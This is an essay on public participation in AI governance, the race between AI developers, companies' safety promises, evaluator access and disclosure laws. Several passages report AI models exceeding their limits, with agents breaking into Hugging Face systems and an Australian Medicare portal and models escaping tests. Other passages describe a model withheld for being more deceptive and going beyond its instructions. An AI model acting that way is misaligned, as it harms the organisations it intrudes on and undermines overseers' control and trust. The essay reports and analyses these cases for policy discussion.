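One early attempt, the People's Panel on AI, had just 11 members, chosen to reflect the diversity of England's population. The British campaign group Connected by Data brought them together in autumn 2023. They attended public events in London around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit and questioned people who worked on AI, but the panel was not part of the summit itself. They then called for a global body to govern AI and for a British system that gave citizens a central role in decisions. Connected by Data later designed five possible kinds of citizens' assembly on AI, including one that would review such summits and scientific reports.

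A larger assembly met in November 2025, when 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. In response, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them volunteered for all four days. A weighted lottery then picked a group that resembled the region's population in age, sex, education and politics. The lottery corrected some of the imbalance among the volunteers, who were more likely than other respondents to have a degree, but it could not include the roughly nine in ten people who had ignored the letter.

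The participants heard from Professor Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, two members of the Swiss parliament and a speaker from the civic group CH++. They then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to check that AI meets ethical standards.

The participants also asked for lasting funding for AI research, and named EPFL as an example of where the money could go. This is a little awkward, because EPFL hosted the assembly and one of its professors gave the introductory talk. But the recommendation may have been sincere, since the participants rated EPFL's neutrality highly and universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the survey before the assembly.

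On average, the participants viewed AI more favourably afterwards. One might expect the opposite from the experiment with mock articles, in which bad news had the stronger effect. Hearing both sides for four days may calm people down, or these particular speakers may have been reassuring. A second assembly with different speakers would help to tell which.

Nobody in government had promised to act on the proposals. The organisers said they would publicise them and look for ways to bring them into future debates. In Scotland, a one-day meeting of 99 people in spring 2026 likewise led to a report recommending a citizens' assembly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The meeting was not quite a citizens' assembly itself, because its participants were stakeholders.

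### What AI companies have asked

Companies have consulted far more people than these assemblies have, but about narrower questions. In 2023, OpenAI funded 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. One question it suggested was when an AI system should criticise public figures. Landemore, one of the programme's advisers, says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it never grew to match OpenAI's reach.

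In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI exercise, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. In some areas, that model gave less biased answers than one trained on the company's own principles. The exercise partly answers Lovely's complaint about market research, because market research does not usually let the public write some of a product's rules.

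But the exercise had little lasting influence. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from it, about respecting disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. As Landemore points out, a small internal team wrote it with help from outside experts and Claude itself, and without a similar public vote.

Meta held the largest discussions. In 2022, almost 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying in its virtual-reality services. Two later forums, each with more than 1,000 people, covered matters such as whether chatbots should tell users they are chatbots and how long companies should keep data.

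The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own deliberative process, shares Lovely's objection that such exercises never ask whether to build the technology at all. It adds that OpenAI kept all decision-making power, and that the participants in Anthropic's exercise influenced only part of the model's training. The institute also complains that some of those participants' principles, such as "AI should be more convenient", show that nobody had explained the task well. That criticism is a bit harsh, because customers may know they want convenience without knowing how a model works. But the example does suggest that the participants thought of themselves as customers.

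None of these exercises let the public decide whether a company should race. One could defend this, since a company can promise to change how its chatbot talks but not that its rivals will slow down. The companies could still have asked people about decisions a single company can make alone, such as how much danger to accept for an earlier release, or whether to delay a model until outsiders had tested it.

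The Swiss participants had more freedom because they picked their own issues. They could have proposed that their government seek an international agreement to slow the race, but they did not mention the race in any of their 20 proposals. They said that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", but responded by urging politicians to act faster.

They may still have cared. In the survey before the assembly, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Switzerland does not host the leading competitors, so its citizens may have preferred to work on things their own government could change. An American or Chinese assembly might be more likely to discuss the race.

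*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) argues that a global assembly would be well placed to challenge the race between states because its members would not all belong to one side. Such an institution was already being set up when the paper was written, but its first planned topic was climate change.

### Asking everyone and hearing from a few

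Governments usually consult the public by publishing a document and inviting anyone to comment. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three such consultations on AI and concluded that the governments were not really listening.

| Country and dates | Submissions | Who replied | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, June–August 2023 | 510 | 36% of the published submissions came from individuals | A detailed interim response and a temporary expert group |
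| Colombia, January–February 2024 | 73 | 58% came from academia | A final plan six days after comments closed |
| United States, February–March 2024 | 326 | 74% came from individuals | A report that did not explain how comments had influenced it |

Colombia's consultation was the least convincing. The government published its draft plan two days before inviting comments, left the draft out of the announcement, and closed the consultation after about a week. The final plan kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, but the final plan does not mark any resulting changes.

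The American consultation dealt most directly with the AI race. Officials asked whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a copy. Publishing them spreads control over AI, but it also helps rivals, including Chinese ones. The consultation had 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. Officials announced it in an official journal and in speeches at Washington think tanks, so it mostly attracted people who already had a stake in the subject.

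Less than 1 percent of each country's population took part, as Aaronson and Moreno stress, but that share matters less than whether the people who reply resemble those who don't. Even 1 percent of Americans would be more than three million people, and no official could read all their answers to 52 questions. The 40 people in Lausanne may have represented their region better than the 510 submissions represented Australia.

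Aaronson and Moreno are also too severe on Australia. They say it did not change its policy in response to comments, yet they report that its government held a town hall with 345 people, explained which concerns led to which measures, and set up the expert group after people asked for specialised oversight. It is hard to know how much more a responsive government would have done, because officials can listen to a suggestion and still have good reasons to reject it. Colombia and the United States disclosed too little for anyone to tell whether they had listened.

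Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, only 32 percent of people think their government would be likely to adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation. If potential participants also doubt that their answers will matter, better advertising alone will not persuade many of them to spend an evening answering 52 questions.

### Panels that go home

Some political scientists doubt that choosing better panels would fix this. They argue that democracy depends on organised groups that last, such as parties, unions, churches and social movements. People work out what they want partly by belonging to these groups. The groups also have reasons to compromise, since they will have to deal with each other again. A citizens' assembly disbands after it reports, and a politician who ignores it loses nothing.

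This is close to Dewey's idea of a public that organises around a shared problem. One example is the American dispute over the formula that decides which patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families gained a place in it. The participants took a decade to agree on a formula that most of them could accept.

Another is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, 46 Muslim centres and community organisations, and about 500 child-care centres. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while many of its Muslim members approved. The coalition survived because the two groups' leaders had negotiated with each other for years. A year later it helped to win a large package of social legislation in a state senate where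 its allies had a majority of one.

AI companies have reason to fear an organisation like that more than a panel of 40. But this approach has weaknesses in an AI race. The kidney dispute lasted more than six times as long as Gan's racing companies take to get through the most dangerous period. Organised groups also speak mainly for their members. Data-centre neighbours and illustrators can organise because they know what AI is doing to them, while people who might die in a future accident or be saved by a future medicine don't know who they are. The Kenyan nurse from earlier would have little chance of joining an American coalition, but a global lottery could at least select her.

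Panels and lasting groups could help each other. A citizens' assembly could recommend a limit on the race, and a coalition could then punish politicians who ignored it. Even the critics accept that panels have a useful supporting role.

After the Yellow Vest protests in France, President Macron asked 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose climate policies and promised to pass their proposals on unfiltered, but he later rejected or weakened many of them. Landemore counts this as evidence that assemblies work, while her critics count the French assemblies as a failure. Both views have some support, because the citizens produced a detailed set of policies but had no way to make Macron keep his promise.

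### A consultation by chatbot

In August 2026, Landemore proposed that the companies running the most popular chatbots ask their users what they want AI to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. She argues that these companies are the only organisations that can already hold a conversation with a large part of humanity. She still thinks a global process of in-person assemblies would be best, but fears there may not be time for it.

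Her plan has three stages:

1. AI models would combine the users' answers into a draft constitution for AI within months, and would show where regions disagree.
2. People would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems running the meetings, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, and referendums where possible, would lead up to a global citizens' assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft.

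If powerful AI arrived sooner than expected, the world would at least have the first draft. Landemore compares the draft's likely authority to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have cited for decades.

The plan would avoid some of the problems that Aaronson and Moreno found. Nobody would need to read an official journal to hear about it, and a chatbot could explain a difficult question in the user's own language. The technology for the first stage already exists. In a single week, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI.

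But reaching more people does not make anyone act on what they say. The companies would be no more obliged to follow the draft than Macron was to follow his assembly. Landemore suggests that those who refuse to take part be shut out of joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. That would be a real penalty, but governments and companies would have to agree to impose it, and they include the competitors the draft might restrain.

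The companies would also have a stake in the answers, because people would be judging them. The CBS News and Quinnipiac polls suggest that small changes in a question can change the answers a lot. A developer that wanted to keep racing could skew the results without falsifying anything, by asking what people hope AI will do for them but not how long they would wait for it. Landemore worries more about how the models would summarise the answers, because an investigation by The Economist found that the models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She suggests having models from several companies check each other. Independent organisations could also write the questions and publish a sample of the raw answers.

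The first stage would miss some people, because chatbot users are not a random sample of humanity. Those who avoid AI because they dislike it would be the least likely to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the draft could leave out the citizens of one of the two main competitors unless Chinese companies joined in. Washington could learn from a consultation without them what much of the world thinks of the race, but Americans would get little reason from it to believe that China would slow down too.

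Landemore admits that the first draft would be unrepresentative. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. This is a good argument for starting with an imperfect draft, but it also supports her critics. Women won the vote largely because suffragists organised for decades, not because somebody had planned a second and third stage.

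## What developers and governments have told the public

AI developers and governments usually justify their speed by saying a rival would build the technology anyway. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI made this argument in a May 2023 note on superintelligence. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported that they wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, but did not yet know how to arrange this. They would keep building in the meantime. The technology was getting cheaper every year and more groups were working on it, so they thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

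In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had promised a different response to rivals. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions, so it said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In the terms of the 2013 race model, OpenAI was promising to have no enmity towards a careful rival, though it would decide for itself which rivals were careful.

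### The argument from the rival

Companies have cited competition with China both to ask for government money and to oppose regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this back to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese companies. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. According to the website, the bill, which the governor later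 vetoed, would "let China take the lead on AI."

When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI policy in 2025, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. OpenAI cited rivalry with China as a reason both to build data centres faster and to relax copyright limits on training data.

The administration then used the same argument. Its *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI." It argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. The plan recommends removing regulations, speeding up construction and discouraging states from passing their own rules, but it does not estimate how much extra danger moving faster might create.

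The argument describes the race between firms fairly well. Amodei pointed out in an essay, covered in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If one stopped, a competitor would soon build much the same model. In Gan's simulation, though, rivals slow down a little when one company does, so a company is exaggerating if it says its own pace makes no difference.

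The argument is more doubtful for the race between states because it depends on what China is trying to do. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in AI+, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, which mostly aims to spread AI through ordinary industries. Beijing has not tried to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably require. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

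But intentions may matter less than Transformer suggests. By most estimates, the best Chinese models are less than a year behind, so a Chinese company could build a dangerous model without an order from Beijing. China's leaders could also change their minds, perhaps because Americans keep telling them they are in a race. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said the first line of the American plan had made it very hard for people there to argue for safety rules. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was present, told Transformer about the remark.

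It is harder to say whether people who use the argument believe it. Anthropic cites the Chinese threat as a reason to sell China fewer advanced chips, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's conclusion suits its business, though it may still be true. Anthropic has also refused to sell its models to companies based in China, which costs it money, so self-interest does not explain everything. Transformer accepts that some of the people it criticises are sincere. It also discloses that its own main funder paid for some of the research groups that spread the idea of a race to AGI.

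An offer of a joint slowdown is one test of whether developers and governments mean what they say about the race. When Amodei proposed one in September 2026, his main rivals agreed, but Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins." The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI, as the newsletter writer Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Both governments refused the companies' request for a way out of the race, using arguments the companies had given them for years. However, the companies gave up little by making the offer while neither government accepted it. In November, the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing more advanced models since the proposal.

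### Letters demanding an explanation

In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, did not sign, and he thought AI smarter than humans could not rank high among threats to humanity because it did not yet exist.

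The statement gave no reasons for building AI, so people who disagreed about those reasons could all sign it. But the heads of three companies had now said publicly that their industry might cause human extinction, which made it much harder for them to avoid explaining why they worked in it.

Employees complained a year later that the public could not judge any such explanation. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 13 current and former staff, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, argued that the companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems and had strong financial reasons to keep it quiet. They said whistleblower laws would not help much, because these mostly cover reports of crimes and many of the risks involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop using contracts to silence critics, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with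 boards, regulators and independent experts, and to let them go public without punishment if that failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. In October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that the AI companies were not nearly careful enough. He thought that new rules would not be enough without a change in the companies' culture, according to *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

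The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, went further. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both a broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in." More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

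The heads of the leading American developers did not sign. In November 2026, Amodei repeated his reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about rivals, so in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, even China. If he would not, the rivalry is not his main reason for carrying on.

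Dean Ball, who had helped to draft the *AI Action Plan*, refused to sign for a different reason. He thought the statement was too vague to turn into policy. The condition about the public does have this problem, because it does not specify how much support would be enough, in which countries, or how to measure it. Answers to polls on AI depend heavily on the wording.

Ball signed an open letter in August 2026 that called for "pacing" AI. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he explained that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate." This would be a slowdown relative to the future pace they expect. Many people who told pollsters that AI companies should slow down presumably had a different kind of slowdown in mind.

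### The promises of autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, the companies published several sets of promises and proposals. They had good reason to, because their models had repeatedly escaped from tests and entered other organisations' computers.

| Document | What it contains | Addressed to | Who can check | If a company breaks its word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Companies, customers and the public | The auditor, who reports to the board committee | No legal penalty |
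| OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, 18 November | A safety review before a model moves to the next stage | The general public | OpenAI's own committees, and outside evaluators on some questions | OpenAI decides |
| Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 30 November | A delayed model, a 14-day rule and proposals for new laws | Congress, rivals and the general public | Mostly Anthropic itself | No penalty, unless it misleads investors |
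| OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, 30 November | Limits on superintelligence, if developers agree on standards | Other frontier developers | Nobody named | Nothing stated |

Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported. The signatories meant to give companies, customers and the public more confidence in AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. But they chose no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different tests.

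Amodei's essay mixes promises with proposals. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists five principles that he wants Congress to turn into law:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models, including models they only use internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test models, with the power to block dangerous ones.
3. Outside evaluators must have nearly the same access as employees.
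4. Companies must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a new model can build its own successor without human involvement.
5. Regulators must be able to stop the training or use of models that pass set levels of ability without matching safeguards.

Anthropic has promised less than it wants the law to require. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones. Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment. A company can reasonably accept a shorter wait than it wants imposed on everyone, because a shared wait does not help its competitors. But the proposals should not count as things Anthropic has done. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence outright, responded to the essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams'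 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Anthropic had also circulated a milder draft law among congressional offices in September. Under it, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, and federal law would override some state rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to include and that the company would revise the section on state law. Mowshowitz quotes and rejects his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In his essay two months later, Amodei was firmer, writing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

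Outsiders cannot directly confirm the six-week delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. However, the post believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market listing documents, where a false statement can have legal consequences. Investors had stronger grounds than the public for trusting what Anthropic said about the same delay.

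Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Only Anthropic would know when it had reached that conclusion. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models improve, contained firmer commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally until a new version dropped them in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz advises people to read the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments," because Anthropic can change it at any time.

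Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, made a serious argument for such flexibility. He argued that researchers could take decades to understand AI risks fully, so companies should adopt rough safety rules early and improve them as they learn. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their rules and whether they answer open questions. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. His argument works well when a company corrects a badly designed test, but the public also needs a way to tell a correction from a retreat. A retreat seems more likely when a company drops a promise to stop just as the promise becomes hard to keep.

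In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

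They suggest measuring ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. At one in five, its perplexity falls to 5, so lower scores are better. OpenAI published its models' scores over time. But outsiders cannot verify them because they come from OpenAI's own code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its model much more capable without approaching the limit.

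Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Altman repeated this in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and called it "a very deep question." Neither proposed a way to decide it, such as a vote or an assembly, even though they had admitted in 2023 that they had none. They also did not say who would enforce the limits.

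In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now reviews each model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. This was a change from *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which promised safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only at the higher "Critical" level. Before the change, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an internal test, when a check just before release would have come too late.

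OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors already write them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and does not claim to have reached that standard. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would stay under human control.

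OpenAI has sometimes acted on bad test results. It scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond its instructions, as Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* describes. Giving up a release is a bigger sacrifice for a company than publishing a principle. But the decision was OpenAI's own, and an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee its safety reviews.

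### What outsiders can see

In September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-level" access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the four could receive source code, training data and unreleased models. That is much more access than outsiders usually get, but less than employees have. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that the evaluators could not read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

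Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers can then know that something is missing, even if they cannot see what it is.

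In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report about catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned the methods Anthropic had used to show it, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This outside review gave the public information that Anthropic's conclusion alone would not have provided. The doubts about the methods also matter for the next model, because a weak method may still indicate that the risk is low after it has grown.

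In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had invited METR to examine internal data but then removed much of the evidence from the published version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This is a fair reason for secrecy in a race between firms. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes it harder for rivals to stay slow together, so this secrecy could make Amodei's joint slowdown less likely.

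A reviewer can only examine what a company agrees to show it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was a harder test of disclosure because the people with the most reason to know were outside the company. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

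The delay matters even though the damage was small. For about three months, Australian officials could not check the portal for harm, warn anyone or ask OpenAI for an explanation, and people trying to judge whether AI companies had their systems under control lacked a relevant fact. The Hugging Face intrusion became public faster, as the company noticed it and announced it. OpenAI said the following week that its models were responsible, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. When the victim does not notice an intrusion, the public depends on the developer to detect and disclose it.

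### What the law requires

In June 2025, Amodei argued that companies might stop volunteering information as their models became more powerful, so the law should require them to keep publishing it. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* described his proposal for a national standard. Congress has not passed one, but two American states and the European Union now require some disclosures.

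| Law | When it applies | What the public gets | What officials get | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A safety framework and reports on models, much as in California | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
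| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request, and serious incidents involving the most powerful models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These laws mostly require companies to describe the dangers they have looked for and the precautions they take. They do not require companies to explain why they are racing, or to ask anyone's permission. The accord, Amodei's 14-day rule and OpenAI's agreements with evaluators are all voluntary.

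SB 53 gives some voluntary promises legal force. Large developers must write and follow their own safety frameworks, and California can fine them for breaking their own rules or making materially false statements about following them. But this gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for the law, alongside its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that backed SB 53, criticised it as weaker than the main policy and said it contained nothing binding about models the company uses internally.

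The laws might not have helped Australia much either. Under SB 53, critical incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in with minor effects could easily be neither. Even if it did count, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's emergency services office, which keeps such reports confidential. The law would not have required OpenAI to tell the government whose portal its agent had entered. The Kenyan nurse would be in the same position if an agent broke into her hospital's computers.

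In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control." A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents it would not publish in a blog post, though this may take years.

Anthropic now thinks disclosure is not enough. It supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but by June 2026 it wanted compulsory outside testing and a government agency able to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on AI research, and only above a certain scale of training. Mowshowitz supports audits but doubts they would restrain a company determined to get around them, because someone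 must still decide what a good risk report contains and whether a particular one is good enough.

All of these duties fall on developers. Governments also have decisions to explain, such as whether to restrict chips, approve models or seek an agreement with a rival, and they too have often explained them in private. In 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, organised nine meetings on AI at which technology executives spoke to senators without the public or the press present. The Senate has never released a full record of them. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that this secrecy helped cause several AI bills to fail, because people outside the meetings never understood the proposals or why they were needed. Schumer blames Republicans for abandoning the negotiations.

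## The public as spectators: rankings, betting and news coverage

Schumer's closed meetings kept the argument over AI among senators and executives. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider thought that the outcome of a conflict often depends on how many people it draws in, which he called the scope of conflict. *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957) gives the example of a conflict between Tom and Dick. If Harry steps in, the balance between the two sides changes permanently, whatever he does.

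In a book three years later, he wrote that every fight has a few people at the centre and an audience around them, and the audience is as likely as not to decide the result. Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, quotes the passage in *Schattschneider*. Spectators who join a fight rarely split evenly between the sides, so the losing side has a reason to bring them in and the winning side has a reason to keep them out.

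Appeals to free enterprise, privacy or local control can confine a dispute to the people already in it. Schattschneider thought the most effective method was to keep the dispute out of politics. He argued that this is why people who want to keep conflicts private tend to attack the government's power to intervene. Onlookers have little to demand if no public body can act.

### Who wants a bigger audience

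Employees who think their company is moving too fast usually lose that argument at work because the executives decide, and some then raise it outside the company. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

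Their opponents have mostly tried to limit who gets to decide. Sacks wants companies to set their own pace. Trump called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* reported. A month earlier, the White House had decided not to publish its AI framework, according to a headline in the center's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

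The companies fit the theory less well. Amodei was running one of the leading developers when he publicly called for a slowdown. A company that is winning the race can still need outsiders' help to get something it wants, such as a rule that binds its competitors.

Some AI companies also want federal law to override state law, which would move the fight to a larger arena. Schattschneider calculated that taking a dispute from a village of 1,000 people to a state of 3.5 million multiplies its scope by 3,500. Based on size alone, the companies should prefer the states, but the makeup of an audience can matter more than its size. They may prefer Washington because they expect to do better there, and because winning once costs less than winning 50 times.

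Schattschneider also warned that the greatest danger to a campaign is often a bigger, unrelated conflict that draws away its audience. He considered nationalism the most divisive force of his time. Someone who is losing an argument about whether AI companies should slow down can start one about whether America should beat China. People may then end up on the same side as companies they distrust.

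### A scoreboard made of votes

Spectators cannot see much of the race between firms, since most of it happens in data centres. Rankings give them a score to follow. One of the best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. Arena then calculates the model scores that best fit all the votes.

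The scores work much like chess ratings, in which only the gap between two players matters. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,539 points, and another Google model, Argon, was second with 1,528. With an 11-point lead, Carbon should win about 51.6 percent of its comparisons with Argon, excluding ties, an advantage few users would notice.

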